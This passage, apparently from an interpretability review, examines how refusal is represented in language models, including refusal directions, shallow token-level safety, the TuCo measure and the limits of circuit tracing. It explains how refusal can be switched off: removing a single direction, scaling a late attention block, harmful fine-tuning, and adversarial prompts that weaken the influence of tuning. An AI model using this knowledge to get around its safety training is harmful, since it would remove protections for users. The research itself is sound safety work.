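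Joad and colleagues explain this with a core of features that many kinds of refusal share, plus others specific to a style or subject. But the categories are not interchangeable. After the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Their feature analysis covers only the token just before the response, so it cannot show how much of the earlier processing the categories share.

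### Recognising harm and refusing

Chat models refuse most harmful requests and few harmless ones, so a direction calculated from the two kinds of request might represent harm, refusal or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated harm from refusal by studying cases where a model mistakenly accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

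When the model wrongly accepted a harmful request, its activity at the last token of the user's instruction resembled its activity for other harmful requests. By the last token of the prompt, after the formatting tokens that introduce the assistant's turn, it resembled the activity for other accepted requests. The model therefore seems to represent harmfulness at the end of the instruction and its decision at the end of the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues also often found "harmful request" features on the tokens between the user's request and the assistant's turn.

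*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges that the later pattern could also arise because the model misjudges how harmful these requests are. To test this, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so the answer for a harmful request no longer sounded like a refusal. Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction usually left it at "No", even though the same steering makes the model refuse such requests. The refusal direction can therefore cause a refusal without changing the model's judgement of harm.

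The harmfulness direction may partly measure which token ends the instruction. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), that token explained the values of such a direction in 71 of 75 training runs. Two requests might therefore differ along this direction just because they end in different tokens. This is a bigger problem for the comparison of token positions than for the question test, in which steering changed the model's stated judgement.

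Recognition and refusal also seem to occur at different depths. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a classifier identified harmful requests from layer 16 activity with an AUROC of 94.6%, but changes to later processing could still reverse the refusal.

The most detailed account is Kompella and Mahajan's *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026). They studied Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages, which refuses harmful requests less reliably in some languages than others. The model's middle layers represented harm along nearly the same direction in all six languages tested. The change that accompanied refusal was almost perpendicular to this direction and grew towards the output, from a size of 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at the last layer.

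In the last layer, the MLP block raised the refusal logit by an estimated 9.5 and the attention block lowered it by 8.9. When Kompella and Mahajan halved the output of that attention block, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, with a small loss in its ability to predict ordinary text. Judging by location, refusal looks like an output-stage behaviour that a small change in the last layer can switch on.

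The late layers still depend on the earlier recognition of harm. Adding the harm direction at layer 10 while Sarvam-30B computed one token made a refusal more likely at that layer, but the effect disappeared by the output. When the researchers added it at every token the model generated, it refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones. The signal apparently acts through the text the model writes while reasoning. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also had a late block that promoted refusal and attention that opposed it. That model does not write out its reasoning, so the finding about generated text comes from Sarvam-30B alone.

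None of this measures upstream dependence, because the base model may already have had the harm signal that Sarvam-30B's late layers rely on, and Kompella and Mahajan did not run the four-cell test.

A model's ability to recognise harm can also survive training that weakens refusal. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), classifiers could still distinguish harmful from harmless requests in three code-writing models after harmful fine-tuning, with late-layer AUROCs above 97%. Because each model had its own newly trained classifier, this shows that the information was still present, but the original safety mechanism may have changed. Zhao and colleagues likewise report that harmful fine-tuning left the harmfulness signal largely intact.

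### Why the first few tokens matter

Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training is shallow after comparing tuned and base models token by token. On harmful answers, the two models' probabilities differed much more over the first few tokens than over later ones. The tuned models' refusals also began in a few standard ways. Llama-2-7B-Chat started with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its responses to 330 harmful instructions.

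They then gave base models the opening of a refusal and let them continue. With "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% in Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% in Gemma-7B. Base models have learned from ordinary text that people who refuse a request rarely go on to fulfil it. Tuning can therefore make a whole response safe by changing only its first few words, much as beginning with "To" improved maths solutions.

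*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that training has this effect because the rest of a refusal is easy to predict once it has begun, so the model learns little from the later tokens. Different training can spread the effect out, as the staged method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* did. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess a conversation before making a decision, and the effect of this training extends across the assessment and peaks near the decision.

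These findings are about token depth, which is not one of the five measures. The first word could still result from a long computation. In Haiku's graph, the chain from the weapon's name through the "harmful request" features leads to one token, "I". Training could act mostly on that token and still change many of the steps that lead to it.

### How much tuning contributes to one response

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how much tuning contributes to a model's processing of a single prompt, which they call the Tuning Contribution. They run the tuned model, and at every layer they also pass its current residual stream, x(ℓ), through the base model's version of that layer. If f is everything a layer adds to the stream, then

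pretraining part = f_base(x(ℓ))

tuning part = f_tuned(x(ℓ)) − f_base(x(ℓ))

They add up each part over all layers at the last token of the prompt, which gives two vectors, P for pretraining and F for tuning. The Tuning Contribution is

TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, if ‖P‖ is 30 and ‖F‖ is 10, TuCo is 0.25.

Three kinds of adversarial prompt, written to get around safety training, generally lowered TuCo. TuCo was also lower when such a prompt succeeded than when it failed. It predicted success with an AUROC above 80% in four of six models, but did no better than chance in Llama 3 8B, where almost none of the prompts succeeded. Nuti and colleagues conclude that these prompts work partly by weakening the influence of fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, scaling the tuning part up or down changed the models' behaviour,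 which fits this conclusion. However, a correlation across prompts does not establish why each prompt succeeded.

TuCo can also detect the influence of tuning when the output no longer changes. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat prompts with more and more examples of refusals, followed by a harmless question. The model soon began refusing to answer the question. With further examples, TuCo kept rising even though the first word of the answer stayed the same.

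The measure can miss some changes. F is a sum, so a change at layer 10 cancels out if layer 20 makes the opposite change. TuCo also counts all the output of layers that tuning left alone as pretraining's contribution, even when those layers are responding to something a tuned layer wrote. In the painkiller example, the output of the later components that serve the role goal would count towards P if tuning had not altered them. A deeply integrated behaviour could therefore have a low TuCo.

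### Refusal by each of the five measures

Refusal resembles the late rule more than the other three mechanisms in the painkiller example. It uses many features that pretraining probably supplied, and its final steps are narrow enough that removing one direction can disable it. It also partly resembles the role goal, because Haiku's "harmful request" features are active mainly in conversations with an assistant. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that localised refusal components are evidence that some refusal behaviour is modular, but do not show that safety as a whole is just an added filter.

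| Measure | Evidence | Verdict | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Middle layers represent harm, and late layers turn it into a refusal | Recognition in the middle, expression late | Moderate: several models agree, but the most detailed account covers one |
| Upstream dependence | Late layers use an earlier harm signal, which the base model may already have had | Unknown | Weak: tracing a tuned model does not isolate what tuning added upstream |
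| Breadth | Many components build the refusal direction, but removing it largely stops refusals | Broad at the start, narrow later | Strong for the narrow step, moderate for the number of routes |
| Sharing | Different kinds of refusal share core features, and particular harms have features active on ordinary text | High among refusals and for the inputs, low for the refusal direction itself | Moderate: removing the direction has little effect on other abilities, but few experiments test the inputs |
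| Resistance | Changes to one direction or harmful fine-tuning can disable refusal, while information about harm remains | Low for refusal, higher for recognising harm | Strong for refusal, moderate for recognition |

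## How the replacement model can misstate depth

The graph of Haiku's plain refusal contains a chain of features between the weapon's name and the word "I". The number of steps in such a chain depends partly on the transcoder, because the graph describes the local replacement model rather than the original model. A transcoder can merge several steps, miss a step, or reach the right output by a different mechanism from the original model's. Most of these faults make a behaviour look shallower than it is, but per-layer transcoders can also make it look deeper.

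### Merged steps

Ameisen and colleagues traced the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which should end in "Denmark". With per-layer transcoders, the graph contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), these all became features in layer 1.

Such repetition, which Ameisen and colleagues call amplification, probably offsets the effect of normalisation. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and normalisation divides by its size, so whatever an early layer wrote fades unless later layers write it again more strongly. Per-layer transcoders need a separate feature for each repetition, while a CLT needs only one.

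Suppose the four-edge route in the two invented painkiller graphs is a chain of this kind. Its three features all stand for medicine, instead of medicine, danger and caution. A CLT would merge them into one feature, leaving a route of two edges:

| Graph | Mean path length before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly direct | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.0 |
| Mostly indirect | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.6 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.0 |

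Path length no longer distinguishes the graphs. If the three features repeat one another, 2.0 is the better figure, and the per-layer graph made amplification look like a series of inferences. But if a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merged medicine, danger and caution in the same way, it would remove from the graph the steps that made the behaviour integrated. The average path lengths on one prompt, 2.3 for a CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders, therefore don't show which kind is more accurate.

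The Copenhagen graph seems to contain both kinds of step. In the per-layer version, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. None of these interactions appears in the CLT's graph. Ameisen and colleagues accept that if they also happen in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

An experimenter could help to tell amplification from a real intermediate step by blocking what the middle layers write and strengthening the early feature to compensate. If the middle layers only amplify, this should restore the answer. If they turn "danger" into "caution", strengthening "danger" should not be enough.

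### Shortcuts that sparsity rewards

Training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can favour merging steps even when they are different. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this in a toy model that computes with true and false values and whose real circuit is known. A CLT can rewrite the model's multi-step circuit as a sum of single steps that produces the same behaviour.

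The sparsity loss helps to explain why. It adds a penalty of tanh(c · ‖d‖ · a) for each active feature, where a is the feature's activation, ‖d‖ is the length of its decoder vectors joined together, and c is a constant. Suppose c = 1 and an early feature has an activation of 2 and one decoder vector of length 1. Its penalty is tanh(2) = 0.964. If the feature gains a second decoder vector of length 1, so that it also writes the result of the next step, ‖d‖ rises to √2 and the penalty rises to tanh(2.83) = 0.993. This shortcut adds 0.029 to the loss, whereas a separate feature for the next step, with the same activation and decoder length, would add 0.964.

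The saving is possible only if early features can recognise every case in which the later step would occur. Replacing one general step may take many specific features, but a CLT with millions of features has enough to cover the common cases.

The Dallas graph may contain such a shortcut. Its direct route from "Dallas" to "say Austin" could be an association that Haiku learned, or the "Dallas" features could be writing directly to later layers part of what Haiku computes through "Texas". Per-layer transcoders can't skip layers in this way, so a route that is also short in a per-layer graph is better evidence of a direct link.

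### Missing steps

A CLT also fails to capture some of what the MLPs do. Ameisen and colleagues report these figures for their largest CLTs:

| Model | Features | Active features per token | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18L | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

18L's replacement model matched 18L's next-token prediction 50% of the time, but the test used only tokens that 18L predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The two probably agree more often on ordinary text.

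In an attribution graph, the missing activity appears as error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues measure its importance with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that does not come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that one can trace all the way back to the prompt's tokens. For one prompt, the scores were:

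| Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two graphs have similar gaps at each node, but the gaps affect the per-layer graph more, probably because its routes are longer. If 20% of every node's input comes from error nodes, the fraction of influence that survives a route of k edges is 0.8ᵏ, which is 64% for two edges, 41% for four and 21% for seven.

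At this rate, the mean path length of the mostly indirect painkiller graph would fall only from 3.6 to 3.4, but just 46% of its influence would be traceable to the prompt, compared with 59% in the mostly direct graph. A low replacement score can therefore reflect long paths as well as a poor transcoder.

Pruning widens the gaps because the nodes it removes also count as errors. In the graph for "The International Advanced Security Group", the completeness score was 0.70 at the default threshold.

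Errors can also concentrate in one part of a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitals that asked for malicious software, and the model refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. Refusal features were active on the tokens that introduce the assistant's turn, but the researchers could not trace what had activated them.

Without the error nodes, this refusal would look like the chat reflex from the painkiller example, which starts at the formatting tokens. But in Haiku's graph for a plainly worded request, refusal features received input from features for particular dangers. The scrambled request may have activated similar features that the CLT failed to capture, since its training data contained little text of this kind.

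The replacement model can also misstate the depth of behaviours added by fine-tuning if the transcoder was trained on the base model, as the Gemma 2 experiment with edited facts showed. The length of a route that ends at an error node is unknown, so such a route should not count as evidence of a short route.

### Predictions that weaken with distance

Error nodes at least show where something is missing. The problem is harder when the features reconstruct the model's activity well but respond to changes differently from the original model. The rank correlation of 0.72 between graph influence and the effects of removing features is encouraging, but that test applied each change over only three layers, starting at the layer the feature reads from.

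Ameisen and colleagues also made the same changes in the local replacement model and the original, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. A cosine of 0.8 means the error can't be lower than 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, whatever the size of the effect, so most of the error at this point comes from a difference in direction.

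Over more layers, the directions drift apart and the sizes become badly wrong, especially with larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes go wrong because the local model's normalisation factors are fixed, so nothing rescales a change as it grows. Per-layer transcoders gave directions about as accurate as those from CLTs, but their errors built up slightly faster after several layers.

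These results mean that a claim about one step is more reliable than a claim about five steps in a row, though they don't show whether a chain in the graph is too long or too short. The lower reliability of claims about long chains is a problem for research on integration, because long chains are the evidence for it. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by testing a chain in pieces, as in the swap of "Texas" for "California".

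### The right output by the wrong mechanism

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how a transcoder can learn a different mechanism from the one it is imitating, even within a single layer. The note is informal, and Olah asks readers to treat its results as preliminary. The original layer takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each one, which it can do with two neurons per number:

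y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an additional feature that activated on this complete input and produced the whole output. Its ordinary features for the first three numbers shifted so that they no longer responded to the repeated input.

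The transcoder memorised that input because doing so takes only one active feature, whereas the true solution takes three. The original layer has no special mechanism for it. Such memorisation happens only when the training data contain repetition and the training penalises active features.

Suppose the memorised feature has the activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes this value in the first three places. The input (1, 1, 1) gives the correct output, (1, 1, 1). If an experimenter changes the first number to 0.5, the original layer outputs (0.5, 1, 1), but this feature writes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The transcoder matches the layer perfectly on the repeated input, but it makes each output depend on all three numbers, which the original layer does not do.

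In a language model, a feature like this would make a behaviour look shallower and less shared, because one specific feature would replace several general ones. Chat data may encourage such features, because every conversation contains the same formatting tokens and many refusals open with the same few words. A transcoder trained on this data might learn a single feature for the stock refusal, even if the model builds the refusal from general features. This is a conjecture, since the toy example has one layer and no language.

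Olah suggests a possible remedy. The Jacobian of a layer is the table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Adding the penalty

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

to the loss would push the transcoder to respond to small changes as the original layer does. In the toy example, this removed the memorised feature, although it left some of the ordinary features slightly wrong. Comparing the full tables would be very expensive in a real model, but comparing the layers' responses to random small changes gives the same penalty on average. Olah does not think a perfect match would be desirable, because superposition probably adds small effects to the Jacobian that a good description should leave out.

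Sometimes several mechanisms fit the available evidence equally well, and researchers then call the question of which one is right non-identifiable. Suppose a model warns the user only if a text mentions a medicine, mentions a dose and comes from someone about to take the medicine. The model could do this in two steps, combining the first two conditions in one layer and adding the third in the next, or in one step, combining all three at once. Both mechanisms give the same outputs for all eight combinations of conditions. Researchers could distinguish them by changing the intermediate result, provided they knew where to find it.

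Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that identifiability is critical to understanding why interpretability research is prone to false discoveries. Their title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, so it found brain regions that seemed to respond. Méloux and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders, and even causal analyses, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate with its own uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives.

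Researchers could test a claim that a behaviour is deep against the alternative that a single-step mechanism produces the same output. They could also randomise a model's weights, train a transcoder on the randomised model and measure the path lengths. If paths in the randomised model averaged 3.5 edges, an average of 3.6 in the real model would be little evidence of integration.

### A known circuit as a test

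These arguments show what can go wrong but not how often. One way to find out is to trace a mechanism that researchers have already worked out by other means. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, does this for prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons in GPT-2 Small lower the scores of years before the starting year and raise those of later years.

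Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and 59% token accuracy, then built a graph for the 1711 prompt. Several of the features with the strongest direct edges to the likely answers were clearly relevant. Many were active just before larger numbers or later dates, and one responded to a later date in Roman numerals.

But these features worked somewhat differently from the known neurons, which compare the two years and so favour different years depending on when the war began. The CLT feature with the strongest edge to "18" mostly favoured high numbers whatever the starting year, so it could promote 62 even after 90. Another affected the output only for starting years between 6 and 14. Goodfire notes that each feature was measured alone, so together they might still compare the years properly.

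The replication supports the claim that CLTs find relevant features, but it does not test path length, because the researchers selected features by their direct edges to the output. The replication also suggests that a CLT can split one general operation into several narrow features. Two prompts with different starting years could then appear to use different mechanisms and to share less processing than they do.

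### Tracing neurons instead

Some researchers avoid these problems by not using a trained replacement model. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons describe circuits as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoders, but they selected the neurons with the strongest activations, whereas Arora and colleagues selected neurons by using gradients to estimate each one's effect on the output.

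Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, use this method in a system that also labels the graphs automatically. They run the original model unchanged, then calculate gradients backwards from the output. During the backward pass, each nonlinear step acts as a fixed multiplier and the attention patterns stay constant. A neuron's score is

score = activation × gradient of the summed logits of the five likeliest tokens

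and the graph includes only neurons whose score exceeds 0.5% of that sum. It needs no error nodes for reconstruction failures, because nothing has to reconstruct the MLPs. It also can't contain features that a transcoder memorised or merged. The fixed multipliers are still an approximation, so researchers need interventions to check these graphs too.

ADAG groups neurons that depend on the same parts of the prompt and affect the same outputs, then uses language models to describe each group. When Arora and colleagues tried it on questions about state capitals with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the groups included "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", much like the supernodes in Haiku's graph. The automatic descriptions predicted which tokens drove each group about as well as human descriptions did (average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78), and predicted the effects on the output better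 (0.81 against 0.65). ADAG found the same two-step pattern without a transcoder, so it is less likely that CLT training created the pattern, although this evidence comes from a different model.

Neuron graphs can still overstate depth, because each neuron writes only from its own layer and every round of amplification appears as another step. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Researchers might therefore identify repeated steps by comparing what the neurons write, then merge them while keeping distinct steps, such as medicine, danger and caution, separate.

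The number of neurons involved creates the opposite risk. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of these neurons represent related concepts. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report a more manageable number for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in these MLPs raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

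Other models need a larger share of their neurons. For the same rise in loss, inneratom-ai had to keep 37.9% of the neurons in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 21.5% in the largest. When so many neurons contribute, a cut-off for individual neurons can remove a whole step. If a step supplies 80% of the output score through 400 equal neurons, each contributes 0.2%, which is below ADAG's threshold of 0.5%. The step would disappear from the graph, and the behaviour would look shallower than it is.

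## What frozen attention, silent features and backup routes hide

Even if a transcoder reproduced every MLP perfectly, with no error nodes or merged steps, an attribution graph would not show why attention heads attended where they did, which features stayed silent, or which components would have taken over if another had failed. It would also describe only one prompt. These gaps can change the conclusion about how deeply a behaviour is integrated, most often by making the behaviour look simpler than it is.

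### Copying without the choice

With attention frozen, a graph shows what a head carried between tokens but not why it attended there. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts. For example, when a prompt describes happy visits to an Aunt Sally and then breaks off just after a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku supplies "Sally". In the graph, features on the earlier "Sally" raise the logit for "Sally", partly directly and partly through "say Sally" features. The graph doesn't show the more interesting step, which is how the model chose which earlier word to repeat. Attention heads called induction heads made that choice by attending to the word that had followed "Aunt" before.

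The graph for a multiple-choice question leaves out even more. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, Haiku answers "B". In the graph, this answer comes from a feature on the tokens after "(B)" and from the letter itself. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model used that knowledge to direct attention to option B. Someone who measured path length would find a short route from a letter in the prompt to the same letter in the answer, and might call a knowledge-based answer superficial.

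The role goal in the painkiller example could look like the chat reflex for the same reason. Suppose the model's representation of danger makes an attention head attend to the drug's name, and the head then copies information that raises the logit for "Please". With attention frozen, the graph would show a direct link from the drug's name to "Please" that leaves out the representation of danger.

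Ameisen and colleagues' intervention experiments can't correct this, because they also freeze attention patterns. An experimenter could run each intervention twice, once with attention frozen and once with it free to change. A large difference would show that the features act partly by redirecting attention.

Even a copying edge can represent different amounts of computation. An update on the Transformer Circuits Thread reports induction heads at every depth of a model. Heads in early layers often copy literally, while heads in middle layers match words more loosely.

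### Explaining where a head attends

In July 2025, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to cover these choices. A head gives each earlier position a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights. If x(q) is the residual stream at the position doing the attending (the query) and x(k) is the stream at the position it might attend to (the key), then

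score = x(q)ᵀ W x(k)

where W is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. Kamath and colleagues write each stream as a sum of features, plus a constant and a reconstruction error. Multiplying out the sums gives one term for every pair of features:

contribution of the pair (i, j) = a(i) · a(j) · v(i)ᵀ W v(j)

Here a is a feature's activation and v is its vector. In an invented example, a query-side feature for "a letter is needed" has an activation of 2, and a "correct answer" feature on option B has an activation of 3. Their vectors contribute a factor of 0.5, so the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to B's attention score.

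Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge, to find which heads need explaining. This is impractical with ordinary transcoder graphs, because information can travel between two distant features through many chains of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a path across five layers can pass through any one head or skip them all at each layer, which gives 13⁵, or about 371,000, possible paths. The researchers therefore used sparse autoencoders to place features in the residual stream at every layer, and drew edges only between neighbouring layers, so that no edge can pass through more than one head in sequence.

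In the Aunt Sally prompt, the important heads attended to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could match, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic names for aunts. In the multiple-choice question, the heads tended to attend to "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a choice between options. The route therefore includes an assessment of correctness that the original graph left out, although error nodes prevented the researchers from fully tracing how the model computes it.

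Kamath and colleagues asked a model whether a banana is yellow. They expected it to work out the colour of a banana and then compare it with the stated colour, but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and others did so when it didn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". Some of the same heads also helped check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

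In this example, the comparison happens in the attention scores. A graph with frozen attention would show information moving from "banana", but not the comparison that determined which heads moved it. If such a graph contains no features for checking an answer, that is only weak evidence that the model did not check it.

The method still leaves part of the attention pattern unexplained, because each position's share of attention also depends on the other positions' scores. Suppose positions A, B and C have scores of 1, 4 and 1, and all other positions receive negligible attention. Softmax then gives B 91% of the attention. If A's score rises to 4, B's share falls to 49%, even though every term in B's own score is unchanged. To explain why a head attended to B, we may therefore also need to explain why it gave A little attention. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position,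 but they have to look for important negative ones by hand.

Their choice of features also has two drawbacks. Edges that pass through MLPs are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied. And because every edge joins neighbouring layers, all routes from the bottom of the network to the top have the same number of edges, so path length in such a graph can't distinguish a direct link from a long inference.

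Other groups have tried to make attention traceable while keeping transcoders. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* presents a version of circuit tracing by the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. This version adds separate nodes for attention and lists the pairs of features that caused each node to attend where it did.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model further so that it attends to fewer positions. After this training, it took 3.4 times fewer heads in GPT-2 and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions to account for 90% of the attribution along an edge. But the extra training changes the model, so a researcher who wants to know what earlier fine-tuning did would have to show that the mechanism survived. Circuit tracing still usually freezes attention, and the survey *Understanding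 AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it that way.

### Features that stay silent

An attribution graph contains only active features, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being off. Lindsey and colleagues found an example in Haiku, where features for the assistant's role activate "can't answer" features by default. If the question concerns a familiar person or thing, other features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers.

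Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant features add 3 to the pre-activation of a "can't answer" feature with a threshold of 1. A question about an unknown name leaves the pre-activation at 3, so the feature is active. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activates "known entity" features that subtract 4, which lowers the pre-activation to −1 and switches the feature off. The graph for the answer "basketball" then shows how the model retrieved the sport, but not how it came to treat the question as answerable.

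Mistakes can arise in the same way. In one case, Haiku apparently recognised a researcher's name, wrongly treated this as a sign that it could name one of the researcher's papers, and made up a title. This happened partly because the "can't answer" features were silent, so a graph of the invented title would omit that part of the cause.

This gap matters most when training has made a model stop doing something. For example, further tuning might teach the painkiller chatbot to give pharmacists a plain number. Features for the user's profession might suppress the features for caution, leaving the base model's route to the number in place. The graph would then look much like the base model's, and a researcher might conclude that tuning had simply removed the warning, even though the tuned model's answer would depend on the user's profession.

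Ameisen and colleagues recommend comparing pairs of similar prompts. To find the "can't answer" circuit, they used questions about Michael Jordan and an invented person, Michael Batkin, then looked at the features active for at least one of the two questions. Researchers can add a silent feature to the graph and trace what kept it below its threshold. For the painkiller chatbot, researchers could ask the same question twice, once as a pharmacist and once as a parent.

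The remedy is partial because someone has to guess which contrast matters. Nearly all of the transcoder's millions of features are silent at any one token, which is too many to inspect. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching automatically for features that would become active if one other feature were removed. This search would still miss a feature that several others suppress at once.

### Ablation and self-repair

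Removing a component and watching the output may not reveal whether the graph has missed something, because models often have other ways to reach the same answer. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes on almost every prompt they studied and call this "the rule, not the exception". In the Michael Jordan question, one route leads from the player to basketball, and another leads from the word "sport" to sports in general.

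Later layers can also change their behaviour after an ablation. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 32-layer language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed 1,209 factual statements. They compared each layer's direct contribution to the top answer's logit with how much that logit fell when they ablated the layer. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less than the direct contribution. They had expected it to fall by at least that much, since an ablation should also disrupt later steps.

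Removing one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At that rate, removing a layer that directly adds 2 to the answer's logit would lower the final logit by only 0.6.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual attention heads on ordinary text. They define

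self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

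Perhaps 30% of the repair came from normalisation alone. A head that supports the likely answer usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the residual stream, so removing it shortens the stream. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains, so this part of the repair doesn't require another component to replace the head's contribution.

The best-known backup components belong to a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads mainly supply the name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers Mary's lead over John by only 0.28 logits, from an original 2.57. This drop of about a tenth understates the three heads' role, because eight backup heads compensate for their removal. Removing all eleven heads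 does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component while the model is intact. Both have no effect when removed, and their activations and gradients can match too. The difference appears only after the main components are gone, so the researchers score each candidate u by

growth = effect of removing u after the main set − effect of removing u alone

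This score distinguished the eight known backups from other heads with an AUROC of 94.1%, compared with 66.5% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When researchers started by removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 40%, so the result depends on removing the right heads. Researchers must therefore know the main route before they can look for its backups.

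*Every Ablation Is a Dose* questions whether these components are dormant at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four instruction-tuned models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons gradually, from its normal value (λ = 1) to its value for the opposite answer (λ = −1), and measured how much each later component supported the original answer:

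contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the main neurons, and γ is the slope. Of 81 later components, 68 had a clear slope, and for 52 of those it was negative. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight. It opposes the main neurons' signal, and opposes it less when that signal weakens. The apparent repair would then be a reduction in opposition that was there from the start.

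This distinction affects the verdict on breadth. Here are two invented models in which an answer leads by 4 logits, and removing the main component reduces the lead to 2:

| | Main component | Other support | Backup | Counterweight | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a backup, intact | 4 | 0 | 0 | None | 4 |
| After removing the main component | 0 | 0 | 2 | None | 2 |
| Model with a counterweight, intact | 5 | 2 | None | −3 | 4 |
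| After removing the main component | 0 | 2 | None | 0 | 2 |

The ablation gives the same result in both models. In the model with a backup, a new route produces the answer. In the model with a counterweight, the remaining support was already there before the ablation, and the counterweight added none. Removing the suspected backup or counterweight while the main component is still working would distinguish the two models, because the lead would stay at 4 without the backup but rise to 7 without the counterweight.

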